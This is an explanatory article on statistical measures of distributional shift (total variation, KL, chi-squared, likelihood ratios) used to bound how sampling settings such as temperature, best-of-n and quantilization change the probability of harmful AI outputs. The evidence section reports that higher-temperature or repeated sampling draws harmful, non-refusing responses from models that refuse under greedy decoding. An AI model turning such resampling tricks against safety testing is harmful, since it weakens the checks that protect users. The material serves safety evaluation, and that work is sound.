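# Measures of distributional shift in sampling and selection procedures

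## Sampling procedures and the settings that control them

Measures of distributional shift quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. They come from statistics and information theory, and they matter for AI because many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random. A chatbot asked the same question twice will often give two different answers, but each possible answer has the same probability both times if the model and sampling settings stay the same. Together, these probabilities form the system's output distribution.

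Operators can change this distribution without retraining the model. They can turn up a setting that makes the text more varied, or draw several answers and keep the one that a scoring program ranks highest. Each procedure has a control parameter, a number the operator sets to change the output distribution. A safety test at one setting is evidence about that setting only, unless something limits how much the distribution changes between settings. The central question is therefore how much the probability of a harmful output, or the average harm, can change when the setting changes.

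### How a language model yields an output distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns each score into a positive probability by dividing the exponential of that score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four candidate tokens, where raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The sampler draws one token with these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the next position.

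The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, any particular long response is very improbable. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in ten billion. Small changes in token probabilities also compound, so a new setting that raises the probability of every token in that response by 1 percent makes the whole response about 7.3 times as probable.

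Some systems use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token instead of sampling. These systems still have an output distribution, since *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats greedy decoding as the special case in which one token has all the probability. The decoding settings are therefore part of the definition of the distribution. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verification tool for language models, makes the same point about probability bounds, which apply to the distribution that the decoding settings define.

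Some AI systems produce continuous outputs, such as a steering angle. No exact value then has a positive probability, so a density replaces the probabilities. A density gives the probability per unit of volume, or per degree for a steering angle. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one. For example, a controller that picks an angle uniformly from a range half a degree wide has a density of 2 per degree within that range. For text, the density of an output is its probability.

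### An example with four responses

Suppose that a model can answer a certain medical question in only four ways.

| Response | Reference probability | Score | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | No |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | No |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | No |
| D | 0.01 | 3 | Yes |

The reference distribution is the output distribution before any selection or adjustment, usually from a model the operator already considers acceptable. For example, output A might be a vague answer, B a somewhat better one, C a detailed and correct one, and D a confident answer that recommends a dangerous dose. A program that rewards detail and confidence scores these answers. It ranks A, B and C sensibly but places D above them all.

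*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, illustrates the same danger with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who optimises as hard as possible may choose only among bad apples. Response D is like the rotten apple because it is rare under the reference distribution, but a procedure that favours high scores makes it more likely.

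An event is any set of outputs, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members. "The response is harmful" is the event that contains only D, and it has probability 0.01. "The score is at least 2" contains C and D and has probability 0.20. In a real system the harmful event contains a vast number of texts, so researchers need a classifier to identify them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to grade each response from 0 to 1 and counts a grade of 0.75 or more as harmful. The risk of a request is then the probability that the response to it counts as harmful.

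Harm can also come in degrees. A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is, and the expected loss is the average loss, weighted by the outputs' probabilities. If D has a loss of 1 and the other responses have a loss of 0, the expected loss is 0.01, the same as the probability of harm. If the vague answer A also has a loss of 0.02, the expected loss doubles to 0.02 because A is so common. For medical questions, *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded loss equal to the share of false claims among those the system keeps in its answer.

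The likelihood ratio of an output is its new probability divided by its reference probability. Suppose the operator now draws two responses and returns the one with the higher score. D is returned if either draw produces it, so its probability is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.25, 0.39 and 0.3401. The likelihood ratios, from A to D, are 0.50, 1.30, 1.79 and 1.99. The probability of D, the harmful response, increases by the largest factor, although it rises by less than one percentage point.

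Likelihood ratios are useful because they connect the two distributions exactly:

expected loss under the new distribution = expected value, under the reference distribution, of (likelihood ratio × loss)

For the harmful response this gives the correct value, 1.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. An operator who has data from one distribution can therefore estimate the expected loss under another without sampling from it. Angell and colleagues use this to measure rare harms. They draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, in which harmful outputs are common, and reweight them by the ratio of the original model's probability to the unsafe version's. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities on the order of one in ten thousand. The distribution that supplies the samples must give a positive probability to every output that the other one can produce, because reweighting cannot account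 for an output such as D if it could never appear in the data.

### What each control parameter does

The main procedures work as follows.

- Temperature is a number by which the sampler divides the raw scores before softmax. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, a change from 1 to 2 makes the least likely token about four times as probable.
- Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones, while top-p sampling, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines it, keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches p. Lowering k or p cuts off more of the tail.
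- Quantilizing returns a random draw from the best-scoring fraction q of the reference distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal by its inventor Jessica Taylor, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. A smaller q means harder selection.
- Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note that n = 1 gives back the reference distribution and that a larger n buys a higher score at the price of drifting away from it.
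- Acceptance sampling draws a candidate from one model and accepts or rejects it by comparing its probabilities under two models. In the version of Prinster and colleagues, the parameter is a cap on the likelihood ratio. A low cap keeps the system close to a safe model, and a high cap lets it approach a more optimised one.
- Calibrated thresholds start from a risk tolerance, the highest expected loss that the operator will accept. A procedure such as *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) then uses labelled cases to choose a cutoff that meets it. A higher tolerance allows a bolder cutoff.

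### Evidence that the setting matters

Experiments with temperature show that these parameters can affect safety. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled new responses at temperature 2.0 to prompts that seven models refuse under greedy decoding. On average, 91.9 percent of the responses were still coherent refusals, ranging from about 84 to 98 percent across models. But in ten samples per prompt, between 14.5 and 38.2 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent non-refusal.

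Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0 for each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the requests under greedy decoding, and to 74.0 percent at least once in 10,000 samples. A greedy test can therefore miss most of the requests for which a harmful response is possible. The higher figure does not mean that the model is usually harmful, since a response with a probability of one in ten thousand has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 samples.

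More random sampling does not always lead to more harmful output. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that attacks generally succeed more often as temperature, top-p and top-k rise, with temperature having the largest effect. But *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found no steady rise in one OLMo-3 model's rate of unsafe answers as temperature increased from 0 to 1.6. At 1.6, the model fulfilled no harmful requests on one benchmark because its text had degenerated. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B flipped between refusing and not refusing rose from 5.1 to 23.6 percent between temperatures 0 and 1.0, but compliance with harmful requests was lowest at 1.0, possibly because the outputs were less coherent.

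An output distribution can thus change a lot while the probability of harm rises, falls or stays about the same. An operator who does not know in advance which outputs are harmful needs a limit on how much the probability of any event can change. The most direct measure of this is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

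### A shift that the operator causes

In machine learning, "distribution shift" usually refers to a change in the inputs, such as when a diagnostic system is used on patients from a new hospital or a chatbot's users start asking about a new topic. Such changes come from the outside world, and the operator generally cannot write down the new distribution.

Prinster and colleagues describe the shift caused by a change of setting as one that the agent itself "will author". The operator may not know how much harm a given response would do, but can compute how probable that response is before and after the change, at least when the model's probabilities are accessible. The operator can then calculate the likelihood ratio, but would have to guess it if the shift came from outside.

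This advantage depends on other conditions staying the same, as Prinster and colleagues acknowledge. The output distribution is specific to a prompt or situation, so changing the prompt changes the distribution. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A tight limit on the effect of temperature does not limit the effect of rewording.

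### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The size of a shift means little unless we know which two distributions were compared. The same measures are used for three different comparisons, and a reassuringly small value for one can be irrelevant to another.

The most common comparison is between the new setting and the reference. It matters when the evidence of safety is about the reference model, for example, when an operator has tested single draws and now wants to select among many. In the four-response example, going from one draw to 100 raises the probability of D from 0.01 to about 0.634.

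Two nearby settings can produce similar distributions even when both are far from the reference. Moving from 100 draws to 101 raises the probability of D by less than 0.004, but this doesn't show that 100 draws are safe, because the distribution at 100 draws is already far from the reference. Nearby settings also matter when a procedure chooses the setting from data, since slightly different data would have led to a slightly different choice. The guarantee of Prinster and colleagues requires the output distribution to change smoothly with the control parameter, and their cap on the likelihood ratio enforces this.

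Finally, one can compare the implemented sampler, which produces the outputs users receive, with the ideal sampler that the formulas describe. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that his trained quantilizers only approximate the distribution to which the theoretical guarantee applies, so their performance may fall below the guaranteed level.

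For language models, the gap can arise in the inference engine, the program that runs the model. In a study cited by *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Pape and colleagues changed only the engine and kept the weights, prompts, decoding settings, precision and hardware the same. One reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. Some of the differences came from default options that users can correct, and others came from numerical drift in the optimisations that make high-volume serving possible.

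*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) estimates the total variation distance between the output distributions of two engines, vLLM and SGLang, running identical weights of a small Qwen model. The estimate was 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1. If both engines are supposed to sample from the same ideal distribution, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.293 or more away from it. The estimate changed to 0.363 or 0.423 when the same outputs were rescored in batches of a different size. A large distance also does not show that harmful outputs have become more likely, because the event on which the engines differ most may be harmless. Still, an operator who tests a model on one engine and deploys it on another may change the output distribution considerably even if every setting stays the same.

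## Total variation distance and its equivalent forms

Write ref(E) for the probability of an event E under the reference distribution and new(E) for its probability under the new one. Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap between the two:

TV = the maximum, over all events E, of |new(E) − ref(E)|

TV lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only when the distributions are identical and 1 only when they have no outputs in common. The probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most TV. If TV is at most 0.02 and harmful outputs had a probability of 0.01 before the change, their new probability is at most 0.03.

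The definition is awkward to compute with because it requires a search over every possible event. Four responses give 16 events, but 40 give more than a trillion. Several equivalent formulas avoid this search and also show what a given value of TV means in practice.

As an example, suppose the operator of the medical system shifts probability towards high-scoring responses by exponential tilting, which multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of a scaled score and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At one setting, this gives the following distribution.

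| Response | Reference | Tilted | Difference | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.171 | −0.329 | 0.171 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.279 | −0.021 | 0.279 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.481 | +0.291 | 0.190 |
| D (harmful) | 0.010 | 0.069 | +0.059 | 0.010 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.650 |

### Half of the L1 distance

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two densities, which for text are simply the probabilities. TV is exactly half of it:

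TV = ½ × the sum, over all outputs y, of |new(y) − ref(y)|

The proof works by finding the event with the largest gap. Let S be the set of outputs whose new probability is at least their reference probability. In the example, S contains C and D.

1. For any event E, new(E) − ref(E) is the sum of the differences for the outputs in E.
2. Removing an output that is not in S takes away a negative difference, so the sum rises. Adding a missing output from S adds a difference that is positive or zero, so the sum does not fall.
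3. These two steps turn any event E into S. No event can therefore gain more probability than S does.
4. By the same reasoning, no event can lose more probability than the set of all outputs outside S.
5. Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel. The gain of S equals the loss of everything outside S, and TV is equal to each of them.
6. The L1 distance adds the gain and the loss together, which makes it twice TV.

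In the example, C and D gain 0.291 + 0.059 = 0.350 in probability, while A and B lose 0.329 + 0.021 = 0.350. The L1 distance is 0.700, and TV is half that, 0.350. The event with the largest gap is "the score is at least 2", whose probability rises from 0.200 to 0.550.

For continuous outputs, an integral replaces the sum. *Lecture 2* (2025), a set of course notes from the University of Washington, gives the proof for densities using the same set S. If the steering controller has a density of 2 per degree over a range half a degree wide, shifting that range by a tenth of a degree removes a probability of 0.2 at one end and adds 0.2 at the other, so TV is 0.2. The notes also show that for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, TV is about 0.4 times the distance between the means in standard deviations, when that distance is small. Moving the mean by a tenth of a standard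 deviation therefore gives a TV of about 0.04.

### Why the factor of one half causes confusion

The one half is needed because the L1 distance counts moved probability twice, once at the output that loses it and once at the output that gains it. If an operator moves 0.05 from A to D, two entries in the table change by 0.05 each and the L1 distance is 0.10, but no event's probability changes by more than 0.05.

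In *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, Gibbs and Su (2002) define TV as half the L1 distance but warn that some authors use twice this value. The online notes *Coupling*, for example, put a factor of 2 in front of the largest event gap, so their TV equals the full L1 distance and can be as large as 2. By that definition, the tilted distribution has a TV of 0.700.

Mixing the two conventions can produce a false guarantee. Under the doubled definition, the largest change in any event's probability is half of TV. A reader who applies this rule to a value of 0.350 from a paper that uses the other definition would conclude that no event's probability changes by more than 0.175, when one changes by 0.350. The easiest way to tell which convention a paper uses is to check whether the maximum possible TV is 1 or 2.

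### Overlap

The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For an output in S, the smaller probability is the new one minus its gain. For any other output, it is simply the new probability. Adding these up gives 1 minus the total gain, so

TV = 1 − overlap

In the example, the last column of the table sums to 0.650, and 1 − 0.650 = 0.350. The lecture slides *Kullback Liebler 1* (2023) present the half-L1 formula, the overlap formula and the gap on the set S together as Scheffé's theorem.

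### Coupled draws

TV also measures how often two systems must give different answers. A coupling is a way of drawing one output from each distribution jointly, so that each output alone still follows its own distribution. The two outputs may depend on each other in any way. TV is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two outputs differ.

No coupling can get below TV. The tilted system returns C or D with probability 0.550, and the reference system does so with probability 0.200. However we pair the draws, the tilted response must be C or D while the reference response is A or B at least 35 percent of the time, and the two responses then differ. The following procedure reaches this minimum:

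1. With probability 0.650, draw a single response in proportion to the last column of the table and return it for both systems.
2. Otherwise, draw the reference response from A and B in proportion to their losses, and draw the tilted response from C and D in proportion to their gains.

Each system's responses still follow its own distribution. For example, the reference system returns A with probability 0.171 + 0.329 = 0.500, and the tilted system returns D with probability 0.010 + 0.059 = 0.069. The two responses differ only in step 2, which happens with probability 0.350.

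Independent draws from the two systems differ much more often, about 74 percent of the time. This rate is a poor measure of the shift because two independent draws from the reference system alone already differ about 62 percent of the time.

*Lecture 2* uses couplings to relate TV to data tampering. A large sample from one distribution is statistically the same as a sample from the other after someone has suitably replaced a fraction of the entries roughly equal to TV. So a thousand answers from the tilted system are statistically the same as a thousand from the reference system with about 350 suitably replaced.

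Total variation distance also determines how accurately someone can guess which of the two systems wrote a single response, when both are equally likely. The best strategy is to guess the tilted system for C or D and the reference system for A or B. This guess is right with probability ½ × 0.550 + ½ × 0.800 = 0.675, which equals (1 + TV)/2. The probability of a correct guess rises from ½, the same as a coin toss, when TV is 0 to certainty when TV is 1.

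### The limit on expected loss

TV also limits the change in expected loss. If a function f has values between 0 and 1, its expected value changes by the sum of f(y) × (new(y) − ref(y)) when the distribution changes from ref to new. This sum is largest when f is 1 for the outputs in S and 0 for all others, and it then equals TV. Adding a constant to f changes both expected values by the same amount, so TV is the largest gap in expectation over all functions whose highest and lowest values are 1 apart.

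Gibbs and Su write this form with functions between −1 and 1 and multiply by one half. The one half offsets the functions' range of 2, so the two statements agree.

A loss with a wider range scales the limit in proportion:

|change in expected loss| ≤ (largest loss − smallest loss) × TV

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) proves this inequality as a lemma and uses it to bound the expected loss of systems whose data drift over time. The inequality applies to any bounded quantity, including the example's scores, which run from 0 to 3. The mean score rises by 0.738, from 0.710 to 1.448, which is within the limit of 3 × 0.350 = 1.050. For a loss of 1 on D and 0 on everything else, the expected loss rises by 0.059, and the limit is 0.350. This limit is much larger than the actual increase because most of the shift is from A to C, which both have zero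 loss.

TV bounds the change in expected loss only if the loss has a maximum value. If the probability of an output with a loss of one million rises by 0.001, the expected loss can rise by 1,000 even though TV is tiny. The loss must also be the same function before and after the change. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* therefore bounds only the loss on a fixed evaluation metric. An operator who replaces the judge model at the same time as the sampler cannot use TV to bound the combined effect.

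### Adding up changes and processing outputs

TV obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to any third. This follows from the definition because the inequality holds for the gap in probability on every event. In the example, drawing two responses and keeping the better one gave the distribution (0.25, 0.39, 0.3401, 0.0199). Its TV is 0.250 from the reference and 0.190 from the tilted distribution. The sum, 0.440, is larger than the direct distance of 0.350 between the reference and the tilted distribution. An operator who changes a setting in several steps can therefore add up the TV of each step to get an upper bound on the total, though the bound may be loose. KL divergence, a measure based on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, does not obey the triangle inequality, as Gibbs and Su note.

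Processing the outputs cannot increase TV either. For example, a program might translate, shorten or classify each response before the user sees it. If the program is deterministic, any event about the processed text corresponds to an event about the original text, and TV already limits the change in that event's probability. If the program makes random choices, the coupling can use the same choices for both systems, so responses that were identical before processing remain identical afterwards.

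This property makes TV convenient for long pipelines. An upper bound on the TV between two output distributions also bounds the TV between the distributions of behaviour in the software that reads the output, provided that the software works the same way for both. A small TV after processing does not show that the original responses have similar distributions, because processing can hide a shift. In the example, reducing each response to a label of "harmful" or "not harmful" lowers TV from 0.350 to 0.059.

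### How small differences grow over a sequence

Comparing two samplers on a single token is much easier than comparing them on a whole response. The KL divergence between whole sequences is exactly the sum of the expected per-token divergences. TV distance has no such rule, and *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* identifies this as the technical obstacle to computing it for language models. However, couplings give an upper bound on the TV distance between whole sequences.

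Suppose that, whatever text has come before, the TV between the two next-token distributions is at most d. Let both samplers write a response at the same time. As long as their texts are identical, they are continuing the same text, so a coupling can make their next tokens agree with probability at least 1 − d. The texts are therefore still identical after n tokens with probability at least (1 − d)ⁿ. Since TV is never more than the probability that coupled draws differ,

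TV over n tokens ≤ 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ ≤ n × d

With d = 0.001, these limits are as follows.

| Tokens | 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ | n × d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 5.00 |

A per-token difference that looks negligible therefore guarantees very little about a long response. Guaranteeing a TV below 0.05 over 1,000 tokens by this argument requires a per-token difference of at most about 0.00005.

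The simpler limit, n × d, appears in research on training language models. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves it by induction, showing that each further token adds at most d to the distance between the distributions of the text so far. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) has a more flexible version, in which the TV between two sequence distributions is at most the expected sum of the token-level TVs along texts drawn from one of the models. This version is useful when the samplers differ strongly only after unusual passages, because it averages over texts instead of assuming the worst case at every position.

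How tight these limits are depends on the kind of change. Suppose that the reference sampler always outputs the same token, and the new one replaces it with a different token with probability 0.001 at each position. Over 1,000 tokens, the new sampler outputs at least one replacement with probability 0.632 and the reference sampler never does, so TV is 0.632. Suppose instead that both samplers output one of two tokens at random, and the new one outputs the first token with probability 0.501 rather than 0.500. The per-token TV is again 0.001. But over 1,000 tokens, the expected count of the first token rises by only 1, while the standard deviation of that count is about 16. The normal approximation gives a TV of about 0.025 over the whole sequence.

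The position of a difference can matter too. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that learns from responses written by an earlier version of itself, and uses a coupling argument to bound the error this mismatch introduces into the training objective. The bound weights each token's TV in proportion to the number of tokens that follow it, because an early change affects everything the model writes afterwards. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the first token has 999 times the weight of the second-to-last one. The paper's training method therefore allows smaller changes at the beginning of a response than at the end.

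### Large distances without harm

TV depends on how much probability moves, but not on where it goes. If an operator makes a chatbot start every answer with a greeting it never used before, TV is 1, even if all the medical advice stays the same. In the earlier steering example, TV reaches 1 once the range has moved by half a degree, and it stays at 1 if the range moves another ten degrees. When the size of an error matters, the Wasserstein metric may be more suitable. Gibbs and Su define this metric as the smallest expected distance between coupled draws, so it keeps growing as the angles move apart.

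*Kullback Liebler 1* gives a more extreme example using the average of many coin tosses. Suitably scaled, this average approaches a normal distribution as the number of tosses grows, so that both have nearly the same probability of falling below any given threshold. But the TV between them is 1 for any number of tosses, because the scaled average can take only finitely many values, and the normal distribution gives that set of values a probability of zero. For the same reason, a controller that rounds its steering angles to a thousandth of a degree has a TV of 1 from one that does not.

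In all these cases TV overstates the danger, which may cost an operator some performance but does not make a system unsafe.

### Small distances with a large increase in harm

TV can understate changes in the probability of rare events because it measures absolute differences. A TV of 0.01 allows the probability of any event to rise by up to 0.01, no matter how small it was at the start. The probability of a harm can therefore rise from one in a million to about one in a hundred, a 10,000-fold increase. A service that answers a million such requests a day could go from about one harmful response a day to about 10,000.

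This can actually happen and is not just a weakness of the proof. An operator who moves 0.01 of probability from a common harmless response to the rare harmful one produces exactly this result, with a TV of exactly 0.01.

The four responses show the same problem on a smaller scale. The harmful response D becomes 6.9 times as probable under the tilted distribution, but it gains only 0.059 of the 0.350 in probability that moves between responses. The vague answer A loses 0.329 and contributes the most to the distance, although a drop in vague answers is not a concern.

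For some purposes, this insensitivity to rare outputs is an advantage. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* recommends TV partly because it is robust to small changes in which outputs are possible, such as sampling from the 20 most likely tokens instead of the 30 most likely, or censoring swear words. Such changes can make KL divergence infinite. Mao and colleagues favour TV in training for a similar reason. A rule based on the likelihood ratio of the sampled token can penalise a rare token heavily for a trivial change in probability, while the ratio for a common token can stay close to one even when its probability changes a lot. These arguments are good for comparing inference engines or keeping training stable, where the bulk of the distribution matters, but they are much weaker when the concern is a rare catastrophic output.

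TV can still support a safety guarantee when the harm is already fairly common. If 8 percent of a system's claims are false on average, a TV of 0.01 keeps the expected share at or below 9 percent, which may be acceptable. But to guarantee that the probability of a one-in-a-million harm at most doubles, the operator would need a TV of at most one in a million. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the sequence limit would then require the next-token distributions to agree to within about one part in a billion. Few useful changes of setting could meet that standard, so limits on rare harms usually have to come from measures of relative change, such as KL divergence, chi-squared divergence or the maximum likelihood ratio.

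## Divergences that weigh relative changes in probability

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much probability moves. KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and the maximum likelihood ratio also depend on how rare an outcome was before it gained probability. Gibbs and Su illustrate this with ten equally likely outcomes. One new distribution gives 0.6 to a single outcome and 0.1 to each of four others, while another gives 0.2 to each of five outcomes. Both have a TV of 0.5 from the original. But KL divergence is 1.075 for the first, which makes one outcome six times as probable, and 0.693 for the second, which doubles the probability of five outcomes.

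### Definitions

For each output y, let r(y) = new(y) / ref(y) be its likelihood ratio. Then:

KL = the sum, over all outputs y, of new(y) × ln r(y)

chi-squared = the sum, over all outputs y, of ref(y) × (r(y) − 1)²

c = the largest value of r(y)

These measures use the ratio of an output's new probability to its reference probability. KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio under the new distribution, measured in nats. Chi-squared divergence is the variance of the ratio under the reference distribution, where its mean is always 1. The maximum likelihood ratio c is the largest factor by which any output has become more probable.

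When the two distributions are identical, KL and chi-squared are 0 and c is 1. If the new system can return an output that the reference system never returns, all three are infinite, however improbable that output is.

For the tilted distribution of the medical example, the terms are as follows.

| Response | Likelihood ratio | Term in KL | Term in chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
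| B | 0.93 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| C | 2.53 | +0.45 | 0.44 |
| D (harmful) | 6.88 | +0.13 | 0.35 |
| Whole distribution | 6.88 (maximum) | 0.38 | 1.01 |

Responses A and B have negative KL terms because they became less probable, but the sum over all outputs is never negative. The harmful response D contributes about a third of chi-squared but only about a sixth of TV.

### Limits on the probability of an event

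Suppose that an event E, such as "the response is harmful", has reference probability p. Each measure limits how probable E can become.

The maximum ratio gives the simplest limit:

new(E) ≤ c × p

This limit holds because the new probability of each output in E is its ratio times its reference probability. No ratio exceeds c, and the reference probabilities in E sum to p, so the new probability of E is at most cp. By the same argument, the expected value of any nonnegative loss grows by at most a factor of c. Unlike the limit from TV, this one does not require the loss to have a maximum.

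For chi-squared, the limit is

new(E) ≤ p + √(chi-squared × p(1 − p))

and the proof has four steps:

1. Let I be 1 for outputs in E and 0 for all others. The gain new(E) − p is the average of (r − 1) × I under the reference distribution.
2. Since r − 1 averages zero under the reference distribution, subtracting the constant p from I does not change this average. The gain is therefore also the average of (r − 1) × (I − p).
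3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares.
4. The average square of r − 1 is chi-squared, and the average square of I − p is p(1 − p).

The same steps apply with a loss in place of I, so the expected loss changes by at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the variance of the loss under the reference distribution.

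The limit from KL relies on the data-processing inequality: processing the outputs cannot increase KL, just as it cannot increase TV. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use it to reduce the problem to two outcomes. Replace every response with a label that records only whether it belongs to E, and let x be the new probability of E. The KL divergence between the labels cannot exceed the KL divergence between the responses, so

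x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

The limit is the largest x that satisfies this condition, and it can be computed numerically. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give simpler but looser formulas, such as x ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For the tilted distribution, the four measures allow the following probabilities.

| Event | Reference | Tilted | Limit from c | Limit from chi-squared | Limit from KL | Limit from TV |
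|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (harmful) | 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Score at least 2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | none | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The maximum ratio gives an exact limit for the rare event, but its limit for the common event is useless because 6.88 × 0.20 is more than 1. The TV limit is exact for the common event and very loose for the rare one. An operator who knows all four values can use the lowest limit.

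The differences grow as the harm becomes rarer. The limit from c falls in proportion to p. With chi-squared fixed, the limit falls only with the square root of p, so a harm that is 100 times rarer has a limit about ten times lower. With KL fixed, it falls much more slowly still. At a KL of 1 nat, a one-in-a-million event can reach a probability of about 0.095, and a one-in-a-trillion event can reach about 0.043.

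### A one-in-a-million outcome

Suppose that a change of setting raises the probability of one harmful outcome from 0.000001 to 0.01 and scales down all the others in proportion. Their total probability falls from 0.999999 to 0.99, so each has a ratio of about 0.990001. The harmful outcome has a ratio of 0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000. The four measures are then:

- TV = 0.01 − 0.000001 = 0.009999, since only the harmful outcome gains probability.
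- KL = 0.01 × ln 10,000 + 0.99 × ln 0.990001 ≈ 0.0921 − 0.0099 = 0.082 nats.
- Chi-squared = 0.000001 × 9,999² + 0.999999 × 0.009999² ≈ 99.98 + 0.0001, or about 100.
- The maximum likelihood ratio is 10,000.

An operator who looked only at TV or KL could easily mistake this for a minor change. KL is small because it multiplies the ratio's logarithm (9.2) by the new probability (0.01). Chi-squared uses the square of the ratio, so the same outcome accounts for most of its value.

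All four limits hold here, and each, at its exact value, puts the new probability of the harm at no more than 0.01. The simpler KL formula is looser and gives 0.056. The measures differ in how far an operator must reduce them to get a useful guarantee. To ensure that the probability of this harm at most doubles, an operator would have to reduce chi-squared, like TV, to about one in a million or less, and KL to about 0.0000004 nats or less, whereas a maximum ratio of 2 would be enough.

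The next table shows how probable a one-in-a-million event can become when an operator keeps each measure close to its minimum. The measures' scales are not equivalent, but someone might plausibly regard each of the chosen values as small.

| Known limit | Highest possible probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| TV at most 0.01 | 0.010 | about 10,000-fold |
| KL at most 0.01 nats | 0.0016 | about 1,600-fold |
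| Chi-squared at most 0.01 | 0.00010 | about 100-fold |
| Maximum ratio at most 1.01 | 0.00000101 | 1 percent |

KL and chi-squared are therefore better than TV for rare harms, but a useful change of setting is likely to make both too large to guarantee that the relative increase in a harm's probability is small.

### Inequalities that limit TV

Researchers often know the KL divergence of a procedure but want a statement about TV. Pinsker's inequality provides one:

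TV ≤ √(KL/2)

For the tilted distribution, the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.43 on TV, and the actual TV is 0.35. Because TV is the same in both directions, the inequality holds for KL computed in either order, and the smaller KL gives the tighter bound. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) defines TV as twice the value used here, so the constant in its version of the inequality looks different.

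Pinsker's inequality is useful for small KL. Once KL reaches 2 nats, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the inequality says nothing. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality still gives a limit below 1:

TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

| KL (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle-Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| 5 | no limit | 0.997 |

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter upper bound on total variation distance (TV) when the KL divergence is below 1.594 nats, and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives the tighter bound above that. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on training models from human feedback, puts the crossover at 1.626 nats because it uses a slightly weaker form of Bretagnolle-Huber, TV ≤ 1 − ½ exp(−KL). The paper uses the smaller of the two bounds, which always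 held in its simulations but was about ten times the actual distance at small KL.

The same paper shows how to use an average KL over many situations, which is useful when an operator measures KL over a set of prompts. Because the square root is concave, the average TV is at most the square root of half the average KL. This only weakly limits the shift on any single prompt, which may be much larger than the average.

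For chi-squared, the corresponding inequality is

TV ≤ ½ √(chi-squared)

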